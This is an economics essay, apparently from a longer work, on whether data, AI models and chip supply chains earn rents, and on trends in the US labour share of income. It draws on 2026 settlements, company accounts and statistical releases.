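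Search engines are the usual example of a lasting lead. Garicano and Saa-Requejo attribute Google's victory over Microsoft to the loop, since Google had far more searches to learn from. But Jones and Tonetti cite a 2017 study by Chiou and Tucker that found little evidence that keeping records for a shorter time makes search engines much less accurate. Both could be right if Google needed a large flow of new searches and old ones had lost most of their value.

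Farboodi and Veldkamp show that their result depends on how firms use data, which can sustain growth if firms use it for research and development and not only for forecasts. Their model also assumes many competing firms, so it can't be used to estimate how much a dominant firm could charge before its rivals caught up.

### What data earns

The largest disclosed payment for written works is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with the owners of 482,460 books that it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A federal judge approved the settlement in July 2026. By that April, owners had filed claims for 440,490 of the books, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) lists the sums needed to calculate the payment per book.

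| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1,500.0 million |
| Lawyers' fees | −$101.6 million |
| Expenses, administration and awards to the lead plaintiffs | −$20.9 million |
| Left for authors and publishers | $1,377.5 million |
| Divided by 440,490 claimed books | $3,127 per book |

If the publishing contract is still in force, the publisher usually gets half, which leaves the author about $1,564. Writer Beware estimates that the publisher Bloomsbury would receive $21 million for its 14,087 books, using a rounded figure of $1,500 a title. Several parties filed appeals in August, so these amounts could still change.

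The $3,127 is a poor measure of what a book is worth as training data. Anthropic was paying for piracy, for which a court can award up to $150,000 a book. Under Alsup's ruling, it could have trained on a legally bought copy without paying the author anything extra. Anthropic also says that none of the pirated files were in the training data of its commercial models, according to The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). The settlement covers only past copying, so authors can still sue over Claude's output or Anthropic's later conduct.

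Licensing deals are smaller, and few have a published price. Tobitt reports that Meta may pay News Corp up to $50 million a year, and that Amazon pays the British newspaper publisher Reach according to how much it uses Reach's content. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* that Anthropic bought its first news licence, from the Associated Press, in November 2026, after relying on fair use while its rivals paid. Davies (2026) reports in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* that the magazine publisher Condé Nast signed a multi-year deal with Meta in the same month.

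Reddit also licenses its users' posts, but earns most of its money from advertising. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $895 million (EconoTimes, *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further*, 2026), of which advertising brought in $847 million (Rijo, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*, 2026). Data licences and all other sources together brought in at most $48 million.

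These sums are tiny compared with spending on computing power. The OECD cites figures showing that the five largest American technology companies had capital spending of $400 billion in 2025, and a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. At the 2026 rate, they would spend as much as the whole Anthropic settlement in about 20 hours, and as much as a year of Meta's payments to News Corp in 40 minutes. Even if each of Kelly's 99 deals were worth $50 million a year, they would total just under $5 billion, or 0.75% of the 2026 forecast.

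The comparison is rough. Some of the capital spending is not for AI, and data centres last for years, whereas licence fees recur. The total for data also excludes what AI companies pay the firms that hire experts to write examples.

Firms also earn money from data they never sell. Jones and Tonetti's "casual guess" is that data accounts for no more than 5% of GDP. Farboodi and Veldkamp estimate that official US GDP figures for 2003 to 2018 were 3% to 6% too low because they missed the value of data that customers hand over in exchange for goods and services. Both estimates depend on debatable assumptions, but they suggest that firms earn much more from using the data they collect than from selling it. Neither estimate separates rent from a normal return on the cost of collecting the data.

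### Data as labour

People produce much of this data, usually without being paid for it. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl, in their 2018 book *Radical Markets*, and Arrieta Ibarra and co-authors, in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, propose treating it as work. Companies would pay people for their data, and people could bargain together, as union members do. According to Jones and Tonetti, the concern is that people may be underpaid, perhaps because technology companies have market power.

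Market power isn't the only obstacle, because one person's data may add almost nothing even when everyone's together is essential. Suppose an AI model trained on the data of n people is worth

£100 million × n/(n + 10,000).

With data from a million people, the model is worth about £99 million. If one person withdraws their data, its value falls by 98p. A company that pays each person their marginal product, as the bakery did, pays everyone 98p and spends less than £1 million in total. More competition wouldn't fix this. Data is non-rival, so a person could sell the same data to ten such companies, but they would still earn only £9.80.

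The table shows how much the company would lose if people withdrew together.

| Who withdraws | Loss to the company | Loss per person who withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| One person | £0.98 | £0.98 |
| Half of them | £1.0 million | £1.94 |
| 90% | £8.1 million | £9.00 |
| 99% | £49.0 million | £49.50 |
| Everyone | £99.0 million | £99.01 |

A union that represented everyone could threaten to make the model worthless by withholding data. If the union got half the value, each member would receive about £50. But a union with half the people would have hardly more power per member than one person alone, and it would be hard to get the rest to join. If 99% refused to supply data, the remaining 10,000 people could still support a model worth £50 million, and the company could offer each of them up to £5,000 to stay out of the union.

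The authors' settlement drew claims for 91% of the listed books, but it depended on copyright law and a class action. Copyright gave the owners a claim worth at least $750 a book in an ordinary case, and the class action let three authors sue on behalf of the rest. People who write reviews or talk to a chatbot rarely have a comparable legal claim.

Bargaining is more promising for small groups whose data has no close substitute, such as patients with a rare disease or engineers who maintain one type of aircraft. News publishers are trying it too. More than 40 organisations, including *The New York Times* and *The Economist*, have recently joined SPUR, a coalition that sets standards for how AI companies use and pay for news (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*). Publishers can withhold new articles, though an AI company could still turn to publishers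 outside the coalition.

A union cannot take back data that AI companies have already copied, or stop them from using machine-made data where it is good enough. Payments for data would also fall far short of wages. Jones and Tonetti guess that data earns 5% of GDP, so households would get only that much even if they received all of it, while workers now receive about 60%. Households would lose some of the data income if companies raised their prices, as firms do in Jones and Tonetti's model.

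## AI models: whether their owners can charge more than cost

AI companies spend little on data compared with computing power, so there could be a lot left for whoever owns the models. According to premise 4, these owners can charge more than it costs to supply the models. Testing that means separating the cost of training a model from the cost of running it each time somebody uses it.

### Training costs, running costs and short lives

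A company pays to train a model before it can sell it, and the training cost doesn't depend on how many people use the model. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a leading model has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016. At that rate, it rises about 80-fold in five years.

Unlike a recipe, which costs nothing to reuse, an AI model takes time on expensive chips every time it is used. Companies usually charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) explains that a model can read a whole question in one pass but writes its answer one token at a time. For each token it writes, the chips must fetch the entire model from a fast kind of memory that is in short supply. This is why Anthropic charges five times as much for the tokens its Opus model writes as for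 those it reads. One fetch can serve many customers at once, so each answer costs less to produce when the chips are busy.

Models also go out of date quickly. The OECD finds that a language model stays among the best for its price for only a few months. The number of companies that have produced such a model rose from two to eight in three years. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of companies developing language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding grew from 9 to 47.

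Suppose a company spends $600 million on training a model that costs $2 per million tokens to run, and sells 20 trillion tokens a month. If an equally good rival will appear in six months, the company has to earn $5 per million tokens above the running cost to recover the training cost by then, so it breaks even at a price of $7. If the rival will appear in three months, the break-even price rises to $12. The $7 price is three and a half times the running cost but includes no rent. A high markup over running cost is therefore weak evidence for premise 4, which requires owners to earn more than training and running costs combined.

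### Why close rivals cut their prices

If two companies sell equally good models for $7, either can cut its price to $6.90 and win most of the other's customers. The other can then cut to $6.80, and both have a reason to keep cutting until the price reaches the running cost of $2. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox, because two sellers are enough to remove the markup that a single seller could charge.

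Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that AI models come unusually close to meeting the conditions for this result. At least three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make leading models of similar quality at similar cost. Each can serve customers almost anywhere, whereas a railway often had its region to itself. A business that accesses a model through software can switch to another with very little work.

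A price of $2 doesn't cover the cost of training, though, so it can't last unless somebody else pays for that. Otherwise, some companies would have to leave the market, and the survivors could then raise their prices. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), cites research showing that innovative industries tend to develop this way, starting with intense competition and becoming more concentrated as many firms leave.

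Narayanan and Kapur expect thin margins to last, partly because of what happened to earlier builders of infrastructure. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies increased the capacity of their networks 186,000-fold in seven years. Prices collapsed, and the companies lost roughly $2 trillion in market value, while the businesses that used the networks prospered. Their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar, however, thinks regulation held down the profits of railways, electricity suppliers and telecoms companies. If so, unregulated AI companies might make larger profits.

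They also calculate that AI companies would need revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year to recover $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment within five years at a net margin of 5%. This is probably too pessimistic. Net margin is normally what remains after a company subtracts depreciation on its equipment, so the calculation counts the cost of the data centres twice.

The OECD's quality-adjusted index of the price of using language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, roughly halving each year. The index doesn't measure costs, and if running costs fell just as fast, markups would be unchanged. A customer's total bill may still rise, because AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do.

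### Free models a few months behind

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Any company with suitable chips can sell access to it without paying for its training, so the price of access should stay near the cost of running it. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that this limits what the leading companies can charge. They compare the price of $1.15 per million output tokens for MiniMax M2.5, which they describe as the most used Chinese model, with $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

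The ceiling on price is evidently high, since many customers were willing to pay 22 times as much for the expensive model as for the cheap one. A programming task that takes 200,000 output tokens would cost $5 with the expensive model and $0.23 with the cheap one. If a programmer costs $100 an hour, the expensive model is worth the extra $4.77 if it saves three minutes of the programmer's time. Many other tasks, such as sorting emails, may gain nothing from a better model. We also can't tell how much of the price gap is markup, because the two models' running costs may differ greatly.

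Some customers have started to pay attention to the price difference between models. Matt Rogers, who runs the technology company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models is "existential and, frankly, escalating" (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). A consultant also told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month.

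How much a leading company can charge depends on how long its lead lasts, and the evidence on that is mixed. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the leaders on average. Frost and colleagues report that in early 2026 the head of Google DeepMind saw Chinese models rapidly closing the gap. But a commenter on Garicano and Saa-Requejo's essay, who co-wrote one of the policy proposals it discusses, argues that Chinese open-weight models are falling further behind. The commenter cites a May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and suggests that developers' own test results understate the gap.

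A competitor can shorten a model owner's lead through distillation, which means sending the owner's model millions of questions and training its own model on the answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the average answer was 1,000 tokens long, 16 million answers would cost only $400,000 at $25 per million tokens. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives less protection than keeping repair records secret, because the owner has to sell the model's answers to earn anything. The competitor still needs a good model of its own to start from, and the owner can close suspicious accounts.

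Somebody also has to pay to train the free models, and their developers could stop releasing them. Garicano and Saa-Requejo suggest that Europe and other middle powers jointly fund an open-weight model that stays one or two steps behind the leading models. One reader objected that it makes little sense to enter a business because one expects it to be unprofitable, but the proposal is better understood as insurance against a single company locking in the market or rationing access.

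### A lead, reserved chips and learning from use

If one company's model is better than the rest, the company can charge up to the value of the difference, like the owner of better land in Ricardo's theory of rent. Anthropic's 2026 results show how quickly such an advantage can shrink. Its revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes much of the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals' models. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts also reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, or roughly 3.5% of third-quarter sales.

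A company can stay ahead only by spending on the next model. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare AI companies to EMI, the British firm that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. Its chief engineer won a Nobel prize in 1979, but EMI had put all its income from scanners into staying ahead, and by 1980 it needed rescuing.

A shortage of chips can keep prices above running cost even when models are identical. Suppose two companies could sell 100 units of AI between them at a price equal to running cost, but each has enough chips for only 40. Neither gains by undercutting the other, because it couldn't serve the extra customers, so the price rises until customers want only 80 units. The companies keep the extra income only if they reserved their chips earlier at a lower price. If they rent chips at today's price, the extra income goes to the chip suppliers.

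Anthropic, for example, needed more computing power in the third quarter than it had reserved, and Nolan quotes its statement that short-term computing power "currently costs significantly more" than its multi-year contracts. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, puts the bill for this at $5 billion and says the company normally reserves capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. A company that guesses demand correctly, through good planning or luck, can profit from its contracts even if its model is no better than anyone else's. Narayanan and Kapur expect the shortage to pass.

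The owner of a popular model could also learn from its users and keep improving faster than its rivals, as Google may have done with search. Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubt that this will happen generally, except perhaps in coding, because business customers hold the most useful data themselves and the gap in scale between the leading companies and open-weight developers is smaller than the gap between Google and Microsoft. They call a model that improves itself the extreme case, and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it builds one. Narayanan and Kapur point out that an AI company could start learning from users in each industry by paying a single customer well to let it train on that customer's records.

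### Three theses, and a reply about lock-in

Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect competition to hold down the profits of companies that make AI models. They expect chip suppliers to keep a large part of the gains from AI, because chip production is concentrated and hard to expand. They also think that intelligence isn't the main obstacle in most organisations, so they expect much of the benefit to go to businesses that manage to reorganise their work around AI.

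Their example of the third thesis is a tax authority that wants to detect fraud. A current model can already compare declarations and pick out odd ones, but the authority has to justify every decision in law and defend it on appeal, and a better model hardly helps with that. They also mention that the United States spent $27 billion on digitising hospital records from 2009, yet more than ten years later doctors spent about half their day filling them in. On this view, the scarce knowledge is how to run a particular organisation. Premise 3 holds only if companies embed that knowledge in data and models, and so far most of it remains in people and routines.

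Narayanan and Kapur agree that selling access to a model will not be very profitable, but they disagree about what follows, because AI companies can sell other things. For decades, companies that sell software to businesses have kept gross margins (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of supplying customers) of 75% or more, largely because changing software is so disruptive. AI companies can copy them by selling products that become part of a customer's operations and hold its documents, procedures and history.

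The most ambitious version is an AI agent that works as a member of staff. Narayanan and Kapur think Anthropic's Claude Tag, launched in June 2026, may be the first such agent from a major AI company. An agent that works with every team accumulates the whole organisation's tacit knowledge. Unless the customer can move that knowledge elsewhere, it effectively can't stop using the agent. In the boiler example, the know-how would pass from the technicians to a supplier's system, and the repair company would have to pay to keep using it.

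How much extra a supplier can charge depends on what it would cost the customer to switch. If a customer that plans three years ahead would have to spend $3 million to rebuild its systems around a rival's product, the supplier can charge up to $1 million a year more than the rival. But a customer who expects this can demand a discount before signing, so suppliers competing for new customers can end up giving back much of what they later gain from lock-in. Narayanan and Kapur accept that large companies will insist on being able to move their data, and that much of it is stored in other firms' software, such as Salesforce and SAP. They also note that Microsoft and Google can add AI to products that businesses already use, which OpenAI and Anthropic can't easily match.

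Some people also find it hard to leave a model, perhaps because they have lost the skill of working without it or grown attached to its manner. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after users who were attached to it objected to its removal. In work such as legal advice, where customers struggle to judge quality, they may stay with a supplier they trust even if another is cheaper.

So far, little of this appears in contracts. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who can cut their use or leave at short notice. The company has been offering discounts to customers who commit to minimum spending over several years. In June 2026 its contracts guaranteed about $10.8 billion of future revenue, less than its sales that quarter.

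### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. In the first half of the year it had revenue of $16.3 billion, and Kahn reports that serving its customers cost $2.4 billion. That gives a gross margin of 85%, the figure Palazzolo also uses in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. On average, customers paid nearly seven times the cost of serving them, so competition had not yet pushed prices down to running costs.

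The true margin may be somewhat lower. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Anthropic counts its sales through cloud companies' marketplaces at the full price the customer pays. Suppose a customer pays $100, the answers cost $15 to produce and the cloud company keeps $20. If Anthropic records that $20 separately from the cost of serving customers, its gross margin is 85%. If it counted only the $80 it receives as sales, the margin would be 81%.

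The result changes when all computing costs are included. Tully (2026) reports second-quarter computing costs of $5.6 billion in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, and Sacra gives the third-quarter figure.

| Anthropic, 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $2.08 | $1.72 |
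| All operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

At least $6.5 billion of the roughly $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half went on training, research and other uses besides serving paying customers. The third-quarter loss includes $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding those charges and share-based pay, the company made about $2.5 billion, a margin of 15%. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) argued in July, in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, that Anthropic had pricing power and would earn strong profits. They were right about the adjusted figure, but the company made an operating loss under ordinary accounting rules.

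Romer's theory predicts that a firm that must pay for its own research will have a large markup but little profit. But a growing company can also be earning a rent while its accounts show a loss. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $2 billion the next year after running costs. If the company spends $4 billion that year on the next model, it reports a loss of $2 billion, although the first model made $1 billion. If the company could stop training and keep its customers, its profits would be very large. If it would lose them within months, the $4 billion is a cost of staying in business, and there is no rent.

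Investors expect large profits. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that this valued the company at $1.5 trillion. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had raised $141 billion before the offering, which brought in about $79 billion more. Its valuation is almost seven times what investors have put in. To give new shareholders a return of 8% without further growth, it would have to earn $120 billion a year, about twelve times its annualized adjusted profit for the third quarter. The share price is a forecast by investors who know that AI companies could fail. It is evidence of what they believe about premise 4, but it doesn't show whether they are right.

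Much of the money will go to suppliers first. Tully counts seven Anthropic computing contracts worth $630 billion, 70% of which the company can't cancel. By the end of September, its total spending commitments had reached $895.4 billion, or about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Deutscher reports that Google and the chip designer Broadcom account for nearly a third of those commitments, and that Amazon, Oracle and SpaceX each have contracts worth more than $100 billion.

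OpenAI has had a harder time covering its costs. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites press reports of OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, so OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers.

### Nvidia and the rest of the supply chain

If AI has already produced a large rent, the most obvious place to find it is Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI companies use. In November 2026 it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion, or 56 cents of profit per dollar of revenue. Its profit for the quarter was nearly four times Anthropic's revenue.

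Nvidia's rent is partly a return on knowledge. The company owns chip designs and software that programmers have learned to use with its chips, and both embody knowledge just as model weights do. It doesn't own the factories that make its most advanced chips. A rival can't copy a chip design by querying the chip, as it might copy a model, and even with the design, it would need a factory.

But Nvidia also profits from a shortage of factory capacity. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading chips. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite estimates that AI chips used 9% of the output of one of its most advanced production lines in 2025 and will use 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. Nvidia and the large cloud companies have multi-year contracts for that capacity, which newcomers can't get. Garicano and Saa-Requejo add that TSMC and Nvidia ration their customers instead of raising prices until demand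 falls, apparently because they want the market to grow. Customers with an allocation therefore get chips for less than they are worth, and so receive part of the rent from scarce factories.

| Who receives the income | Part that is a return on knowledge | Part that is not |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chip designs and the software that goes with them | Factory capacity it has reserved ahead of rivals |
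| TSMC | Know-how for making advanced chips | Factories that take years to build |
| Memory makers | Designs and production methods | High prices while memory is short |
| Cloud companies | Software for running data centres | Buildings, chips, power supplies and long contracts |
| AI companies | Model weights and research know-how | Computing power reserved at old prices |

No company publishes accounts that show how much of its profit comes from chip designs and how much from the shortage of chips. One way to tell is to watch Nvidia's margins as supply grows. If they hold once factories have expanded enough that nobody has to wait for chips, the profits came from the designs. If they fall to those of an ordinary manufacturer, the profits came from the shortage. Good alternative designs would also reduce what Nvidia earns from its knowledge. Anthropic has contracts with Google and Broadcom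 for Google's own chips, which suggests that some large customers already have an alternative.

TSMC is hard to classify. Its factories are ordinary capital, but money alone can't build a competitor, because few other firms know how to run factories like these. Much of that know-how is tacit and spread across thousands of engineers. This supports the idea that knowledge is scarce, but counts against the idea that it has moved out of people's heads.

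The same few companies operate at several points in the AI supply chain. Frost and colleagues divide the chain into five layers: computing power, infrastructure such as data centres, data, models and applications. The large listed American AI firms were each active in about two layers in the early 2000s and in three or four recently. In the latest period, they took part in nearly 70% of investment deals involving companies that make models. The OECD reports that in 2023 three companies had 74% of the world cloud market and Nvidia had 90% of the market for the type of chip that AI uses most.

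This affects prices because a company that owns several layers can choose where to take its profit. Google designs chips, rents computing power to Anthropic and sells models that compete with Claude. It could offer its own model cheaply and still gain from every extra question that Anthropic's customers ask. Frost and colleagues add that integration can cut costs and that these companies currently compete fiercely. In 2024 the integrated companies made 21% of capital investment by listed non-financial American companies but received only 11% of that group's revenue, so part of their income is an ordinary return on a lot of equipment.

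### What users keep

Suppliers' profits are usually a small part of the gains from a new technology. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total benefit of technical progress in American business between 1948 and 2001. Competitors copied the innovations, prices fell, and customers got nearly all the rest.

Early figures for AI suggest the same. Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The answers implied that users gained $97 billion in 2024 beyond what they paid, while the main suppliers had American revenue of about $7 billion from these products. That revenue was about 7% of the two combined, and the suppliers' profit was smaller still.

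People may not answer such questions accurately, and the market has changed since 2024. Anthropic alone had more than twice that revenue in the first half of 2026, and about 80% of it came from businesses that pay by usage. A business that saves money with AI may keep the savings for a while, but if its competitors use AI too, most of the savings will go to customers through lower prices. Workers benefit from those lower prices as consumers, whatever happens to their share of income.

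However, suppliers' profits may already be large by Nordhaus's standard. At its latest quarterly rate, Nvidia earns about $261 billion a year. If that were 2.2% of the benefits of AI, the benefits would be worth nearly $12 trillion a year, or about 9% of world GDP. The comparison is rough because Nvidia's income includes a normal return, which Nordhaus excluded, but nobody has measured gains from AI anywhere near that large. Either the gains are still to come, or Nvidia's profits will fall, or the suppliers of AI are keeping a much larger share than past innovators did.

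## Labour's share of income

Premise 5 is that AI will move a noticeable part of national income from workers to a few owners. This would lower labour's share of income. The American share has fallen by about 11 percentage points since 2000, to a record low in 2026, but about two-thirds of the fall had happened by 2017, five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Part of the fall also comes from how statisticians divide income between workers and owners.

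### How the United States measures it

The most quoted figure comes from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and covers nonfarm business, which produces about 76% of GDP. It leaves out farms, government, non-profit institutions and households, including the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) sets out the method, which amounts to

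labour share = (employees' pay + estimated pay of the self-employed) ÷ value of output.

Pay includes wages, salaries, employers' contributions to benefit plans and the payroll taxes employers owe. The self-employed don't report how much of their income is pay, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) assumes they earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector. If those employees average $40 an hour, the BLS assigns $80,000 of pay to a self-employed plumber who works 2,000 hours a year. If the plumber makes $100,000, the other $20,000 counts as income from capital. A plumber who works the same hours but makes only $60,000 is counted as having a capital income of minus $20,000.

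The BLS revises its figures as better data come in, and journalists often quote different releases side by side. For the first quarter of 2026, Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs site Indeed, reported a labour share of 54.1%. By August the figure was 53.7%, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026).

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) presents labour's share in the November release as an index in which 2017 equals 100, not as percentages. *U.S workers just took home their smallest share of capital since 1947* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives percentages for 2025, which imply that the share in 2017 was about 56.4%. That figure makes it possible to convert the index to percentages.

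| Quarter | Earlier release | November 2026 release (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 53.8% | 53.8% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 54.1%, then 53.7% | 53.9% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% | 53.3% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | – | 52.9% |

The 52.8% labour share widely reported in September is out of date, although the third-quarter figure was almost as low. The newsletter Popular Information gives 63.9% for the first quarter of 2000, from an older data release. Labour's share has fallen by about 11 percentage points since then, with about 7.5 points of the fall occurring by 2017.

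The Commerce Department's figures look worse. Employees' pay was 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). If the fourth quarter is similar, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees received less than half. This measure covers the whole economy, including the rent homeowners notionally pay themselves, and counts none of the income of the self-employed as pay. Comparing it with the 63.9% for 2000 would show a fall of 14 points, but more than three of those points come only from switching measures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also publishes an annual series for private nonfarm business, which puts the share for 2000 at 67.7% (*Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, 2025).

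### Taxes and prices

The BLS divides pay by the full value of output, which includes sales taxes and customs duties that go to neither workers nor owners. Suppose output is worth 100, with 54 going to workers, 38 to owners and 8 to these taxes. If the government then collects 2 more in tariffs and companies add the whole amount to their prices, output is worth 102 and the measured labour share falls from 54% to 52.9%, even though workers and owners receive the same amounts as before. If these taxes are excluded from output, the labour share is 58.7% in both cases.

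Joel Prakken makes this correction for Haver Analytics, because customs duties have recently surged. In the corrected series, labour's share fell from 69% in 2000 to 61% in 2022 and had fallen no further by the first quarter of 2026. Prakken concludes that AI has not yet reduced labour's share, but adds that the total could hide effects in particular industries. His series ends with that quarter. According to the November figures, the BLS share fell another point over the next two quarters, and tariffs may or may not explain that drop.

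In *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* (2026), Trelysa Long of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, uses taxes to argue that the alarm is misplaced. Long calculates that taxes on production and imports rose by 87% between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries rose by 68%. So part of what workers lost went to the government. But company profits after tax rose by 113%. Long replies that companies kept most of the increase to reinvest, and that dividends and interest payments rose by only 52%. This reply is weak because retained profits still belong to shareholders.

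The latest drop also has a lot to do with prices. Jared Bernstein, formerly an economic adviser to President Biden, gives a useful formula in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*:

change in labour share = growth in pay − growth in prices − growth in productivity.

Pay here means pay per hour, productivity means output per hour, and prices are those of the goods and services that businesses produce. The results below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' September figures for the business sector (nonfarm business plus farms).

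| | Hourly pay | Prices of output | Productivity | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | +5.4% | +2.0% | +3.0% | +0.4% |
| 2025 | +4.5% | +2.4% | +2.2% | −0.1% |
| Year to the second quarter of 2026 | +3.5% | +4.7% | +2.1% | −3.3% |

The last column is in per cent, not percentage points, so a fall of 3.3% lowers the share by a little under two percentage points. In its November release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a fall of only 1.8% for nonfarm business over the same year, so the jump in prices may have been smaller than it first seemed.

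Productivity grew no faster in the latest year than in the previous two, but prices rose faster and pay rose more slowly. Bernstein blames inflation caused by war, which could raise oil companies' profits even without AI. If AI agents were already replacing workers on a large scale, we would expect productivity to grow faster too.

Workers' pay can rise even while their share of income falls, but hourly pay in nonfarm business, adjusted for consumer prices, fell by 0.1% over the year to the second quarter.

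### Owners who also work

In *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013), Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin estimated that the assumption about self-employed people's pay accounted for about a third of the long-run fall in the BLS figure up to then.

Popular Information cites an estimate that a typical construction worker loses up to $19,526 a year in pay and benefits on becoming an independent contractor instead of an employee. The BLS would still assume that the contractor earned an employee's hourly pay, so the measured labour share could stay the same while the worker's income fell.

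Looking only at corporations doesn't fully avoid the problem, because many owners of small corporations also work in them. A surgeon who owns a clinic and earns $500,000 by operating on patients can take it all as salary, or take $200,000 as salary and $300,000 as profit. Changes in American tax law have made the second option more attractive. Bernstein reports an estimate by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that such relabelling explains about a third of the fall in the corporate labour share since 2000, mostly in professional services, finance and health care.

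We can't add the two thirds together, because they concern different measures and periods. But both mean that workers lost less during the long decline than the headline figures suggest. Counting research and software as investment also lowers the measured labour share.

### Depreciation and the business cycle

Some of the income that doesn't go to workers pays for replacing worn-out equipment. Suppose a company's output is worth 100 a year, of which 60 goes to workers, 10 replaces worn-out equipment and 30 is left for the owners. It then installs AI chips that produce another 10 a year but lose 10 a year in value. Labour's share falls from 60% to 54.5%, though workers and owners earn the same as before. When depreciation is subtracted from output, labour's share stays at two-thirds.

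Depreciation matters more for AI than for most investment because companies replace chips far sooner than buildings. The usual measure of labour's share counts depreciation as part of total income, so a data-centre boom can lower the measured share for several years even if nobody makes a profit on the data centres.

Labour's share also moves with the business cycle. In a recession, sales usually fall faster than companies cut pay, so the share rises, then drops again as sales recover. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), an article by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics, compares recent cycles. Before 2000, the share rose again late in each expansion, when workers were scarce and could push for higher pay. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008, it fell more steeply and didn't recover much.

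Since the pandemic, labour's share has behaved more like it did in the older cycles. It rose sharply, fell modestly and then stayed flat, 1.6 points below its earlier level. The bank's economists say those cycles suggest the expansion would have to last longer before labour's share rose again. They wrote in June 2026, before the second- and third-quarter figures came out.

### Other countries

Labour's share of income has fallen less worldwide than in the United States. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, estimated in May 2025 that workers' share of world income fell from 53.0% in 2014 to 52.4% in 2024, a drop worth about $1 trillion a year. The world figure is less certain than the American one because many poorer countries have large numbers of self-employed people and patchy records of what they earn.

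Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton argued in 2020 that even the apparent decline in other rich countries was largely a result of how labour's share was measured. Official figures for corporations outside the United States often include housing and some self-employed people. After correcting for this, Gutiérrez and Piton found that labour's share had fallen in the United States but stayed roughly stable in most of the other advanced economies they studied.

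That makes it harder to blame technology alone. German and French companies can buy the same software and robots as American ones, so something about the United States must also matter, such as its laws, its unions or the kinds of company based there. The kinds of company could still fit the argument about knowledge, because if American companies own software used worldwide, the profits will tend to appear in American accounts.

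### Automation, trade, bargaining and market power

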